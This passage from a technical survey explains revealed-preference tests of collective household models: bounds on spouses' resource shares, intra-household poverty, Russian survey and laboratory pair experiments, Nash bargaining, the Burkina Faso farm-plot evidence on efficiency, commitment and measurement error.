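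Cherchye and colleagues applied this to 2009 survey data on 211 Dutch couples in which both partners had jobs. The goods were her leisure, his leisure and all other consumption, and the price of each partner's leisure was that partner's wage. The budget was the couple's full income, meaning what they would have if both worked every hour not needed for sleeping and eating.

The results depended heavily on what they assumed about the goods. When any good could be private, public or both, the bounds were too wide to be useful. When all goods were private and the members egoistic, the data were inconsistent with the model. They therefore assumed that leisure was private and assignable, and allowed other consumption to be private, public or both. The table shows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the wife's share, in percentage points of full income.

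| | With the collective model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 11.5 | 36.3 |
| Median | 5.2 | 36.2 |
| Widest | 53.3 | 53.9 |

The survey records each person's leisure, so the right-hand column comes from assigning all the consumption first to the husband and then to the wife. The model narrows this range by about two-thirds on average and by more for the typical couple, but for some couples it barely narrows it. On average, the wife's share was between 43.2% and 54.7%.

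For a couple with the average full income of 2,852 euros a week, 11.5 percentage points is about 330 euros, compared with average consumption of 1,029 euros. Any error in the demand function also carries over to the bounds. Each couple appeared only once in the data, so Cherchye and colleagues had to pool different couples, as earlier studies of demand systems did.

### Poverty inside the household

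Official statistics usually count a person as poor if the household is poor, which hides unequal division within it. With bounds on each member's share, researchers can count poor individuals instead. Suppose a couple have 2,000 to spend and the poverty line is 900 a person. If the wife's share is between 30% and 40%, she has at most 800 and is poor, although the household is not. If it is between 43% and 55%, she has between 860 and 1,100 and may or may not be poor. Counting only the people who are certainly poor gives a lower limit on the poverty rate, and adding those who may be poor gives an upper limit.

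The version published in *Econometrica*, *Sharing Rule Identification for General Collective Consumption Models* (2015), uses American survey data. It reports bounds on each member's share that are narrow enough to draw conclusions about individual poverty and about how income and wages affect the division of resources within couples.

A share is still an imperfect measure of how well someone lives. When a couple share goods, a member's share is the cost of everything that member uses, valued at his or her personalised prices. A wife whose share is 40% still enjoys all of the heating, so she may be better off than a single person with the same amount of money. Comparing her with a poverty line for single people requires an estimate of how much the couple save by living together. Economists have usually estimated this saving by assuming that people's tastes stay the same, at least in some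 respects, when they move from living alone to living as a couple. Comparing welfare requires this assumption, although computing the bounds on shares does not.

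## What the tests found in Russian couples and laboratory pairs (2006–2012)

In 2009, Cherchye and colleagues published the first revealed-preference test of the general collective model on real households. They used eight rounds of the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey from between 1994 and 2003, a national survey of how economic reforms affected living standards. They kept only people who lived alone and couples who lived with nobody else, and only if they appeared in all eight rounds. Everyone also had to have a job, because whether people work affects what they buy. This left 108 single people and 148 couples.

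They sorted the purchases into 21 kinds of nondurable goods, including potatoes, tobacco, car fuel and rent. Food made up 40% of spending. They used the average of the prices recorded in each region, then tested every household separately.

| | Single people | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Households tested | 108 | 148 |
| Violated GARP | 0 | 31 (21%) |
| Violated the six rules for two members | | 0 |

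The single people serve as a check on the couples, because someone who lives alone has nobody to bargain with, so the unitary and collective models make the same prediction for them. If tastes had drifted between 1994 and 2003, or if the regional prices had been badly wrong, some single people should have violated GARP too. None did, so Cherchye and colleagues assumed that individual tastes were stable and attributed the couples' violations to shifts in bargaining power. Browning and Chiappori's 1998 Canadian study had found the same contrast between couples and people living alone, using a formula for demand.

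The check is limited because the single people and the couples were different people, and living with a partner may itself change someone's tastes. Single people also fail more often in some data. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, applied GARP to three years of data on three kinds of goods for 463 Dutch people living alone, and 83 failed. In later rounds of the Russian survey, for 2012 to 2014, only 5 of 300 failed, so the Russian result may not carry over to other countries.

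To see when power might have shifted, Cherchye and colleagues went through each couple's record in order and started a new run of periods whenever the next purchase would have violated GARP. For seven couples, this split the record into two consistent runs, observations 1 and 2 and observations 3 to 8. A collective household with a fixed Pareto weight behaves like a unitary one, so each run fits a constant balance of power, and the break suggests one shift. The date of the shift is only approximate. If the third purchase contradicted the first but not the second, for example, a shift after the first observation might explain the record equally well. Cherchye and colleagues inferred the breaks from purchases alone and did not compare them with events that might have changed the balance, such as a pay rise.

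### How often random purchases fail

All 148 couples passed the test for two members, either because they chose efficiently or because the test is too weak to detect couples who don't.

The power of such a test is the probability that it rejects a model when people choose in some other way. Stephen Bronars introduced the usual measure in 1987, using Gary Becker's idea of a buyer who spends the whole budget on a bundle picked at random. A computer generates many such buyers, facing the same prices and budgets as the real ones, and counts how many fail the test.

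Purely random bundles would contain a little of every good, but real households leave out many goods in a given week. Cherchye and colleagues therefore adapted the method so that the chance of a good appearing in a couple's simulated bundle matched how often the couple had bought it. If a couple had bought tobacco in two of the eight rounds, each of their simulated bundles included tobacco with a probability of one quarter. The researchers then divided the budget at random among the included goods, and generated 1,000 random records for each couple.

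On average, 12.6% of the random records violated GARP. The real couples violated it more often, at 21%, so the unitary model describes them worse than it describes random shoppers. The random rate is low partly because eight observations offer few chances for a contradiction. Cherchye and colleagues did not report a rate for the single people, but if it was similar, about 14 of the 108 would have failed had they chosen at random. That none did is some evidence that their choices were consistent.

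Only 0.05% of the random records failed to fit two dictators who take turns. Any record that fits two dictators also obeys the six rules, so at most one random record in 2,000 could have failed the general test of the collective model. The fact that every couple passed is therefore almost no evidence that they chose efficiently.

### Limiting how the couple's shares can vary

Cherchye and colleagues replied by testing narrower versions of the model. They required each member to receive at least a fraction α of the budget in every observation, for instance because either member would leave the relationship if they received less. Shares are valued at personalised prices, so the restriction does not require private goods.

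To test a given α, the computer gives Ann the fraction α of the household's bundle in some observations and 1 − α in the others, and Bob gets the rest. Each person then has a separate record, which must satisfy ordinary GARP. With eight observations, there are at most 256 ways to choose those in which Ann gets the larger share, so this test is much faster than checking the six rules.

The two-good household from the first section shows how the method works. It bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), which violates GARP. Suppose Ann gets 40% the first time and 60% the second:

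- The first time, Ann gets (0.8, 1.6), which costs 4. Her later bundle would have cost 4.8, so she could not have afforded it.
- The second time, she gets (2.4, 1.2), which costs 6. Her earlier bundle would have cost 3.2, so she prefers the later one.

Ann's choices are consistent, and so are Bob's, since his position is the reverse of hers. If the shares move only between 45% and 55%, the method fails. Ann then has 4.5 to spend the first time, when her later bundle would have cost 4.4, so her choices would imply that she prefers each bundle to the other.

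When α is one half, Ann's and Bob's records are each the household's record at half scale, and the test is the same as GARP. When α is zero, it is the test for situation-dependent dictatorship. A pass proves that an efficient couple with these shares could have made the purchases. A failure is less conclusive, because the couple might have divided each good differently or used shares between α and 1 − α.

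The table below gives the number of couples who failed and the percentage of random records that failed. For the last two columns, Cherchye and colleagues allowed the shares to change only at the breaks between a couple's runs.

| Minimum share α | Couples failing, shares free to change | Random records failing | Couples failing, shares change only at breaks | Random records failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
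| 50% | 31 | 12.6% | 31 | 12.6% |
| 47% | 5 | 5.9% | 16 | 12.8% |
| 45% | 1 | 4.1% | 14 | 12.7% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.2% | 9 | 11.6% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.8% | 3 | 11.6% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.05% | 0 | 10.4% |

If the shares can change at any time, letting them vary between 40% and 60% is enough to account for every couple. This is a more plausible model of marriage than one in which the spouses take turns as dictator, but about 98% of the random records pass this version too.

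Cherchye and colleagues put more weight on a different measure of power, the probability that at least one of 148 random households fails, which was 96.3% for a minimum share of 40%. They argued that this was the right measure because they accepted a model only if every household passed. But the probability is high mostly because the sample is large. If each random household has a 2.15% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of 148 fails is 1 − 0.9785¹⁴⁸, or about 96%. The result is good evidence that the couples did not all choose at random, but if half of them had, there would still have been about a one in five chance that nobody failed.

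Restricting the dates of the changes raises the power for individual households to above 10%, but this improvement is partly an artefact. The 117 couples who satisfied GARP have no breaks, so for them the restricted test is GARP, which they had already passed. The other 31 have breaks exactly where their own purchases would otherwise conflict. A couple with two runs is then certain to pass when α is zero, because Ann can decide in one run and Bob in the other. Random purchases don't have this advantage, because the dates were chosen to fit the real purchases. A fairer test would take the dates from outside the purchase data, such as the year one partner's wage rose sharply.

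### Predictive success

A model that excludes almost nothing will fit almost everyone, and a very strict model may fit nobody. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, proposed comparing models by a measure that the German economist Reinhard Selten had introduced in 1991:

> predictive success = pass rate − share of possible behaviour that the model allows.

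Economists usually estimate the second term as the share of random records that pass, so predictive success also equals power minus the failure rate of the real data. It runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that nearly everyone passes a test that random choices nearly always fail. A score of zero means that the model fits real choices no better than random ones. Selten derived the formula, which gives the two terms equal weight, from a short list of axioms.

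Cherchye and colleagues did not calculate predictive success for the Russian couples, but it can be calculated from their figures. For the unitary model it is 79.1% − 87.4%, or about −8 percentage points. For two dictators it is 0.05 points. Among the versions that let shares change at any time, the one with a minimum share of 45% does best, at about 3 points. When shares can change only at the breaks, it reaches about 10 points, although the choice of dates inflates this figure. On this evidence the collective model does better than the unitary one, but neither predicts much about what a Russian couple will buy.

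### Pairs of students with wine, orange juice and M&Ms

In a laboratory, economists can choose prices that make a test powerful and ask who consumed what. For *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights* (2011), Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock recruited 51 pairs of students, 12 of them romantic couples and the rest friends.

The students tasted red wine, orange juice and M&Ms, and then divided a budget of €10 among the three goods in nine choice problems. The prices varied widely. In one problem a centilitre of wine cost 8 cents, a small unit of juice 4 cents and five grams of M&Ms 1 cent, while in another they cost 1, 8 and 4 cents. Each student did all nine problems once alone and once with their partner. Half the pairs made the joint choices first, and the order made no significant difference. The students knew they would receive one of the chosen bundles.

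For every joint choice, the pair also stated what percentage of each good was for each person. Pairs split the budget equally in 29% to 45% of cases, depending on the problem. The two shares differed by about a tenth of the budget on average, and in the most unequal case one person got €9 and the other €1.

Since the split is known, testing the egoistic collective model takes only a linear programme that checks the Afriat inequalities for each person's part of the joint purchases. Bruyneel and colleagues also used the inequalities to limit how much the Pareto weight may vary. In every observation, Bob's weight μₜ must satisfy

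> C/(1 + δ) ≤ μₜ ≤ C(1 + δ),

where C is the same for all observations. If δ is zero the weight is constant, and if δ is very large the weight can take any positive value. Since μₜ = λᴬₜ/λᴮₜ, the limits are linear too.

The two-good household again shows the effect of such a limit. Suppose Ann consumes all of the first good and Bob all of the second. Ann buys 2 units at a price of 1, and later 4 units at a price of 2. With a concave utility function, the last unit cannot be worth more to her the second time, yet she pays twice as much for it, so extra money must be worth at most half as much to her as before. Bob's prices and quantities move the other way, so extra money must be worth at least twice as much to him. His weight must therefore fall to at most a quarter of its earlier value. This is possible if δ is 1, which lets the weight range from half to twice C, but not if δ is smaller.

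To calculate power, Bruyneel and colleagues drew random choices from those that participants had made at the same prices, which makes the random records more realistic than Bronars's. They also repeated the tests with some tolerance for mistakes. With a tolerance of 2.5%, a chosen bundle counts as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most 97.5% of what the buyer spent. All numbers in the table are percentages.

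| | Passed, exact | Power, exact | Predictive success, exact | Passed, 2.5% tolerance | Power, 2.5% tolerance | Predictive success, 2.5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals choosing alone | 92.2 | 82.0 | 74.2 | 99.0 | 65.9 | 64.9 |
| Pairs, unitary model | 90.2 | 82.1 | 72.3 | 98.0 | 63.2 | 61.2 |
| Pairs, collective, constant weight | 62.7 | 97.4 | 60.2 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 85.3 |
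| Pairs, collective, δ = 0.1 | 64.7 | 96.7 | 61.4 | 96.1 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| Pairs, collective, δ = 1 | 82.4 | 93.7 | 76.0 | 98.0 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| Pairs, collective, any weight | 84.3 | 91.0 | 75.4 | 98.0 | 85.0 | 83.0 |

In the exact tests, more pairs fit the unitary model (46 of 51) than the collective model (43), even though the collective model is supposed to be more general. This is because the two tests use different data. GARP for the pair uses only total purchases, while the collective test also requires each person's stated part of those purchases to be consistent over time. The extra information also makes the collective test more powerful.

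The collective model's higher score in the table therefore doesn't show that the unitary model is wrong about what the pairs bought. Unlike the Russian couples' purchases, the pairs' total purchases were almost as consistent with a single utility function as individuals' choices were. The balance of power within a pair may have had no reason to shift during nine choices made in one sitting.

Restricting the weight has a clearer effect. In the exact test, 43 pairs pass, but only 32 do if the weight must be constant. With a tolerance of 2.5%, nearly all the pairs pass even when the weight can hardly change, and the tighter limits give the test more power. Bruyneel and colleagues concluded that a small variation in the weight, combined with small mistakes, describes the pairs best. The advantage of δ = 0.1 over a constant weight comes from two pairs, 49 passing instead of 47, so a slightly different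 group of students might have reversed the ranking.

The eight pairs who failed the exact collective test may still have chosen efficiently, since Bruyneel and colleagues report that all 51 pairs pass if utility functions need not be concave. In *Modeling collective rationality*, an earlier analysis of laboratory pairs, Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2006) found that every pair satisfied the conditions of the general collective model, which allows for shared goods and for people who care about each other's consumption. In *Measuring the willingness-to-pay for others' consumption*, a later experiment with pairs of children, Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2016) found that altruism varied between pairs and was an important feature of their joint choices.

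### A laboratory test of Nash bargaining

Economists find the Nash bargaining model hard to test on households because they cannot observe the threat points. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, created them in an experiment. Each of 116 students chose a favourite drink and a favourite snack, then made nine decisions alone about how to divide a budget of tokens between the two. The experimenters then matched the students at random into 58 pairs, who made nine joint decisions at the same prices. Each pair had the sum of its members' earlier budgets plus 10 tokens. If either person rejected the joint choice, both would get what they had chosen alone.

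The exact conditions for Nash bargaining are not linear, so Cherchye and colleagues used one set of linear conditions that is necessary and another that is sufficient. The two sets gave almost the same results. The table shows both results where they differ.

| Tolerance for mistakes | Collective: passed | Collective: power | Collective: predictive success | Nash: passed | Nash: power | Nash: predictive success |
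|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 84% | 0.61 | 25–27% | 100% | 0.25–0.27 |
| 5% | 96% | 66% | 0.62 | 75% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 96% | 44% | 0.39 | 92% | 96–98% | 0.88–0.90 |

Without any tolerance, three-quarters of the pairs contradict the Nash model. With a tolerance of 10%, 92% of the pairs fit it, while almost no random records do, and its predictive success is far above what the collective model achieves at any tolerance. Cherchye and colleagues took this as strong support for Nash bargaining. The strength of that support depends on whether 10% is a reasonable allowance for mistakes by students choosing between two goods on a computer, which the experiment does not show. The Nash test also uses the students' individual choices, so part of its power comes from having twice as much data.

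These results cover only the 48 pairs who agreed every time. The other ten rejected at least one joint choice, which an efficient pair would never do, because the 10 extra tokens would have paid for everything both members had chosen alone and left something over for each. Counting those ten pairs as failures lowers the pass rate for exact efficiency from 77% to about 64%.

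## Challenges to efficiency, stable preferences and exact data (2007–2026)

Households that fail to cooperate can lose much more than the few tokens lost by the ten pairs of students who rejected a joint choice in the bargaining experiment. The tests described so far assume that household members choose efficiently, that each member's tastes stay the same, and that the economist has exact data. Economists have challenged all three assumptions. Some evidence counts against the collective model itself, while other evidence only shows that a failed test is weaker evidence against the model, or a passed test weaker evidence for it, than it first appears.

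### Farm plots in Burkina Faso

The best-known evidence against efficiency comes from Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives in many households grow crops on separate plots. An efficient household would use its fertiliser and labour wherever they add most to the harvest, no matter who controls the plot, and then divide the harvest according to bargaining power. Each extra bag of fertiliser adds less to a plot's yield than the one before. So if a husband's plot gets five bags and his wife's similar plot gets none, moving a bag to her plot would produce more food in total, and she could compensate him and still be better off.

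In 1996, Christopher Udry tested whether households divide their resources efficiently, using survey data from about 150 households in six villages. He compared plots that members of the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year. Women's yields were about 30% lower than men's on similar land. Almost all the fertiliser went to men's plots, which also got more work from men and children. Udry estimated that the households lost about 6% of their output by dividing fertiliser and labour this way.

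This test doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, since a larger harvest would let the household make everyone better off. If Udry's comparison is sound, no Pareto weights can make these households' behavior consistent with the collective model.

The main objection is that the plots may not have been alike. Udry adjusted for size, soil type and position on the slope, but some differences in fertility are hard to measure. Markus Goldstein and Udry later found in Ghana that people with little local influence, including most women, left their land fallow less often because they risked losing it while it lay unused, so their soil was poorer. Harounan Kazianga and Zaki Wahhaj reported in 2013, again from Burkina Faso, that the household head's plots had higher yields than similar plots belonging to other members, but that men and women who were not heads had similar yields. This suggests that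 the gap depends more on the head's position than on gender, but it doesn't show that households were efficient, because fertiliser could still have raised output more on other plots.

A husband may also hold back fertiliser because he can't be sure that his wife will share the extra harvest. That problem is a lack of commitment, which economists have studied separately. The rejection of efficiency by Dauphin and colleagues, described earlier, also came from poor rural households in Burkina Faso. These studies are good evidence against full efficiency among such farmers, but they provide little evidence about other settings, such as grocery purchases by Dutch couples.

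### Couples who do not cooperate

The non-cooperative model describes what couples do if they are not efficient. Ann and Bob each have their own income. Each decides how much to spend on private goods and how much to contribute to public goods such as heating, taking the other's contribution as given.

Suppose heating costs 10 a unit. Ann buys heating until the last unit is worth 10 to her. Bob enjoys the same heating and would have paid 4 for that unit, but he contributes nothing because 4 is less than 10. Another unit would be worth almost 14 to the two of them, so both could gain by splitting its cost, but neither buys it. An efficient couple would keep buying until the last unit was worth 10 to the two of them combined.

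If all goods are private and neither partner cares about the other's consumption, it is efficient for each to spend a separate income, as shown earlier. A record that passes the test for private goods is therefore consistent with a couple who never coordinate.

The revealed-preference test for the non-cooperative model resembles the collective one. The economist looks for a division of the private goods and for personalised prices of the public goods such that Ann's data and Bob's data each satisfy GARP, but the personalised prices no longer have to add up to the market price. Anyone who contributes to a public good must value the last unit at its full market price, and anyone who doesn't must value it at no more than that price. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2009), in *Degrees of Cooperation in Household Consumption Models*, applied revealed preference to households that cooperate to different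 degrees, and in 2011 they published a test of the fully non-cooperative model.

In a record from an earlier section, the household bought one unit of a different good in each of four observations, at a price of 7, while the other three goods cost 4 each. An efficient couple could have made these choices if all the goods were public, but a non-cooperative couple could not. In such a couple, anyone who helped pay for the unit would value it at 7 and a unit of any other good at no more than 4, and so would strictly prefer the bundle bought to the other three. With four observations and only two people, one person must have helped pay in at least two, and would then strictly prefer each of two bundles to the other, which is impossible.

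There are also records that fit the non-cooperative model but not the cooperative one, so neither model is a special case of the other.

Real couples may cooperate on rent but not on the car. One way to model this is to give each spouse a degree of autonomy θ for each public good, between 0 and 1. If both contribute to a good whose price is P, Ann's personalised price is

> P × [θ + (1 − θ) × Ann's fraction of the payment],

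and Bob's has the same form. When θ is 0, the two prices add up to P, as in the collective model. When θ is 1, each faces the full price. Suppose heating costs 10, θ is one half for both, and Ann pays 60% of the bill. Her personalised price is then 8 and Bob's is 7. They add up to 15, so the couple buy too little heating, though the gap between value and cost is smaller than in a fully non-cooperative couple who both contribute, whose valuations add up to 20.

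A mixed-integer programme can test whether a record fits a given θ. Some records fit an intermediate θ but neither extreme. Others fit a wide range that includes both extremes, so passing the test does not show how far the couple cooperate.

Non-cooperation also complicates two tests from earlier sections. Suppose Ann and Bob both contribute to heating, and the government moves a benefit of 5 from Bob to Ann. If she contributes 5 more and he contributes 5 less, each has the same heating and the same money for private goods as before, so neither has a reason to change anything else. Their purchases satisfy income pooling, the prediction of the unitary model, although they do not act as one person or even cooperate. This happens only if both contribute to the same public good. If they pay for different public goods, the transfer will usually change what they buy.

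The other test is the rank condition on the Slutsky matrix. Valérie Lechene and Ian Preston showed that the departure from Slutsky symmetry generally has a higher rank for a non-cooperative couple than for an efficient one. A rank too high for two efficient people may mean either that a third person has a say or that two people are not cooperating. The count of three decision makers in British families depends on assuming that those families are efficient.

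In *Inefficient Collective Households* (2022), Arthur Lewbel and Krishna Pendakur model couples who may share goods less than they could, for instance by driving separately to the same place, and so get less out of what they buy. But given how much they cooperate, the couples allocate their consumption efficiently. Economists can therefore still use the collective model's methods to estimate how a couple divides its resources, without assuming that the couple wastes nothing.

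### When two consistent planners look inconsistent

The static tests treat each budget as a separate problem. Couples also save and borrow, so economists test whether their choices fit a plan over time. The standard model is exponential discounting, in which a person values utility t periods from now at dᵗ times the same utility today, where d is a number between 0 and 1. People with these preferences are consistent over time, so if they plan today to wait for a larger reward next year, they will still want to wait when next year comes.

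A couple's choices can be inconsistent over time even when each partner's are consistent. Suppose Ann's yearly discount factor d is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5, and the couple weight their utilities equally. Together they value utility next year at the average, 0.7, and utility in two years at the average of 0.81 and 0.25, which is 0.53. They prefer a shared reward of 73 now to 100 next year, which is worth only 70 to them. But they prefer 100 in two years, worth 53, to 73 next year, worth 51.1. If they still weight their utilities equally next year, they will change their minds and take the 73.

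They can avoid this by sticking to the original plan. Bob discounts the future more heavily than Ann, so his weight in that plan relative to hers falls each year to 0.5/0.9 of its previous value.

Adams, Cherchye, De Rock and Verriest turned this into a revealed-preference test in 2014. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, restate the conditions. For one person who discounts exponentially, they are the Afriat inequalities with λₜ replaced by d⁻ᵗ:

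> Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + d⁻ᵗ ρₜ·(qₛ − qₜ),

where ρₜ lists the prices in period t, discounted by the interest rate. In the original inequalities, the marginal utility of money can be any positive number in each observation. A person who can save and borrow would move money between periods until it was equally useful in all of them, so only the discount factor remains to be chosen.

In the couple's version, Ann and Bob each have their own discount factor, utility numbers, share of the private goods and personalised prices for the public goods. Bob's weight in observation t is λᴬₜ/λᴮₜ, so it must be proportional to (dᴮ/dᴬ)ᵗ. The 2007 test allowed the weight to take any value in each observation, but here the ratio dᴮ/dᴬ alone determines how it changes.

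When Adams and colleagues treated the households in their survey as more than one person, they concluded that the households' choices were consistent with each member having stable preferences over time. A couple's apparent inconsistency is therefore weak evidence that either partner is inconsistent. But the test assumes that couples never renegotiate, and later evidence contradicts that assumption.

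### Keeping to an agreement

Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, distinguish three degrees of commitment. At one extreme, full commitment, a couple agree at marriage how to divide resources in every future situation, and their Pareto weights stay constant apart from the effects of different discount factors. At the other, no commitment, they renegotiate every period, so the weights depend on current circumstances.

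Limited commitment lies between these. The couple keep to their agreement as long as both prefer staying to leaving. If one would be better off leaving, that person's weight rises just enough to make staying equally attractive, and remains at the new level until either again has reason to leave. If no new weight would keep both in the marriage, they separate.

Suppose Ann's wage rises so much one year that she would be better off leaving Bob, and then falls back. With full commitment, her weight never changes. With no commitment, it rises and falls with her wage. With limited commitment, it rises and stays higher after her wage falls, unless Bob would then prefer to leave. The table shows what can affect the weight in each case.

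| | Circumstances at marriage | This year's news | Earlier years' news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | Yes | No | No |
| No commitment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limited commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maurizio Mazzocco published the first test of full commitment in 2007. He used American couples' consumption to check whether current news affected their weights, and rejected full commitment. Later studies using inheritances in the United States and pensions in Japan also rejected it. Theloudis and colleagues (2025) added a test of no commitment based on past news, and rejected both full commitment and no commitment for American couples.

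The limited-commitment model could be wrong even if the data reject both extremes, so the 2026 study also tests the direction of the effects. A spouse with more power should get more leisure, so a past wage rise that gave the wife more power should lead her to work fewer hours now, holding current wages and the couple's wealth constant. If it led her to work more, the data would contradict limited commitment as well. Past wage rises are more informative here than current ones because a current rise also makes working more worthwhile, which tends to increase her hours.

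Chiappori and colleagues studied 15 European countries from 2005 to 2019 and rejected both full commitment and no commitment in 11 of them. They could not reject full commitment in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia or the United Kingdom, where wage changes had no significant effect on hours. They could not reject limited commitment in any country, except perhaps marginally in Greece. The pattern of signs is better evidence for limited commitment than the failure to reject it, since noisy data would also produce that failure. But a past raise could affect hours for reasons unrelated to bargaining, for example if it came with a job whose hours are hard to change.

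None of this contradicts the 2007 test, which lets the weights change freely between observations. But it weakens rejections of models that require full commitment, because a couple could fail such a test by renegotiating. It also matters for policy, since a cash payment to wives would not raise their power if couples were fully committed, but could have lasting effects if commitment were limited.

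### Do people keep their tastes when they form a couple?

Estimates of how much couples save by living together usually assume that people in couples have the same tastes as single people. Hubner (2026) tests this assumption without data that follow people from single life into a relationship or show how couples divide their purchases.

Under the hypothesis, single men as a group have the same mix of preferences as men in couples, and the same is true of women. People may still choose partners with similar tastes, but their tastes must not affect whether they have a partner.

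Hubner combines each couple with a single man and a single woman, and asks whether the couple's choices would still be efficient if its members had the single people's preferences. Suppose the singles' purchases show that the man preferred what he bought in the second year to what he bought in the first, and that the woman preferred what she bought in the third year to what she bought in the first. By rule 5 of the collective test, a couple with these preferences would not have chosen their first-year bundle if they could have bought both their second- and third-year bundles and had money left over. If the couple did choose it in that situation, the test rules out this combination of couple and singles.

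This check depends only on the pattern of which bundles people could have afforded. With three goods and three years, there are 64 possible patterns for each single person and 512 for a couple, which makes 2,097,152 combinations of two single people and a couple. Of these, 475,136 contain a couple who pass the collective test. Only 2,996 also contain single people who satisfy GARP and whose preferences the couple could share.

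The test checks whether some mixture of those 2,996 combinations can reproduce how often each pattern occurs among couples, single men and single women. For instance, if many couples' choices can be explained only if the husband has a certain kind of preference, enough single men must have it too. The test finds the mixture that comes closest to the data, then uses repeated random samples to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large. In simulations with 500 households of each kind, it almost always detected a violation when 15% of the population had unstable preferences.

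Hubner applied it to three surveys, using several overlapping sets of years for two of them.

| Survey | Goods | Couples | Single people | Sets of periods | Rejected at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | clothing, food and drink, recreation | 605 | 463 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia | dairy, bread, meat | 252–328 | 212–308 | 10 | 2 |
| Spain | clothing, food away from home, non-durables | 93–154 | 4–15 | 10 | 4 |

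Hubner concludes that preferences are not stable, but only the Dutch result is strong. The Spanish data include so few single people that some patterns are missing among them by chance, which makes the couples harder to match. In Russia, tests on most individual sets of years do not reject stability. When Hubner compared only people of similar ages there, seven of nine tests rejected it at the 5% level. In the Netherlands, tests rejected stability in four of six groups defined by age and education. Results were more mixed for goods that couples share, such as housing and energy, and when Hubner allowed tastes to affect total spending.

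People with identical tastes may also choose differently because they have different amounts to spend. Hubner therefore compared Dutch couples who split their spending equally with single people who spent about as much as each partner did. The test still rejected stable preferences for people with medium and high spending, but not for those with low spending.

Even a clear rejection would not show that moving in with someone changes a person's tastes, because people who like cooking at home may be more likely to live with a partner. Rejection would also be consistent with the collective model, which requires only that a couple's members have stable tastes while they are together. But it would make estimates that apply single people's preferences to couples less reliable, and it would weaken the Russian study's use of single people as a check.

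### Errors in prices and purchases

The exact tests make no allowance for errors, so a small mistake in a survey can make a consistent buyer look inconsistent. Economists often respond by finding the smallest changes to the recorded purchases that would make the data pass, and accepting the model if those changes are small enough. Aguiar and Kashaev point out that any record passes if the economist allows large enough changes, and that the method does not control how often a true model is rejected.

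Their alternative makes an assumption about errors across the population rather than within each household. For surveys, they assume that people may misreport what they bought but, on average, report total spending correctly in each period. Comparisons with official registers in Denmark and Sweden support this assumption, though nobody has made such a comparison for the Spanish survey they used.

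Assuming that reported spending is right on average can be enough to reject a model. Suppose there are two goods whose discounted prices both double from 1 to 2, and every household reports buying one unit of each in the first period and two of each in the second. Households that discount exponentially would not buy more in total after such a rise. Misreporting might explain this for any one household, but if reported spending is right on average, households actually bought an average of two units in the first period and four in the second, so they cannot all be exponential discounters.

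For each household, a computer generates many possible sets of true purchases that satisfy the model's inequalities. It then checks whether these sets can be weighted so that the average error in total spending is close enough to zero in every period. The method needs no formula for preferences and allows tastes to differ across households.

Aguiar and Kashaev used the Spanish data that Adams and colleagues had studied, which covers 185 single people and 2,004 couples. Each household reported spending on 17 kinds of goods in four consecutive quarters. The exact test rejected exponential discounting for similar proportions of singles and couples, but the new test gave very different results for the two groups.

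| | Households that fail the exact test | p-value of the test that allows errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single people | 84.3% | 0.166 |
| Couples | 89.8% | below 10⁻¹² |

Measurement error could account for the failures among single people, but not among couples. In simulations where exponential discounting was true but the data contained errors, the exact test wrongly rejected it 79.4% of the time, so a high failure rate in a survey is much weaker evidence against a model than it looks. The evidence for single people is still limited because there were only 185 of them, while the simulations showing that the new test can detect couples whose partners discount the future at different rates used samples of 2,000. The result also depends on the assumption about errors. When Aguiar and Kashaev assumed instead that people report the quantity of each good correctly on average, they strongly rejected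 exponential discounting.

They then tested the collective version, with two exponential discounters in each couple, and did not reject it. However, they tested only part of what the model implies. The full conditions contain products of unknown prices and unknown quantities, which are hard to compute. Adding Ann's inequality to Bob's removes these, because their private consumption adds up to the household's and their personalised prices add up to market prices:

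> dᴬᵗ(Uᴬₜ − Uᴬₛ) + dᴮᵗ(Uᴮₜ − Uᴮₛ) ≥ ρₜ·(qₜ − qₛ).

Any couple who fit the model satisfy the combined inequality, but a couple can satisfy it without fitting the model, because a large surplus in Ann's inequality can offset a shortfall in Bob's. The result is therefore weaker support for the collective model than passing the full test would be.

Uncertainty about future income could also explain the couples' behaviour. Aguiar and Kashaev tested an implication of a model in which each couple acts as one planner who is uncertain about future income, and did not reject that either (p = 0.249). The data are therefore evidence against the combined assumption that couples plan as one person and know their future income, but do not show which part is wrong.

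Test results also depend on where the errors lie. In a laboratory experiment, 154 people each made 50 investment choices, and only 13% of the participants satisfied GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev could not reject utility maximisation when they assumed that participants misread prices but were right on average. They strongly rejected it when they assumed that participants read prices correctly but made slips in carrying out their choices, again with no bias on average. Economists who allow for errors therefore need evidence about how people make them.

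### Parents who differ in what they produce at home

Households also use their purchases and time to produce things that surveys don't record, such as meals or a good upbringing for their children. If one couple's time with their children does more good than another's, the couples may spend very differently even if they have the same preferences and both choose efficiently. Researchers can then mistake differences in productivity between households for differences in taste, and a change in one household's productivity for inconsistent choices.

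Gauthier (2024), in *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children*, extends the collective model so that the relationship between the time and money parents spend on their children and the children's welfare can differ between households. A household's productivity can also change from year to year. Each parent cares about their own leisure and private spending, shared spending, and their children's welfare. The parents produce that welfare from the time each spends on childcare and the money they spend on the children.

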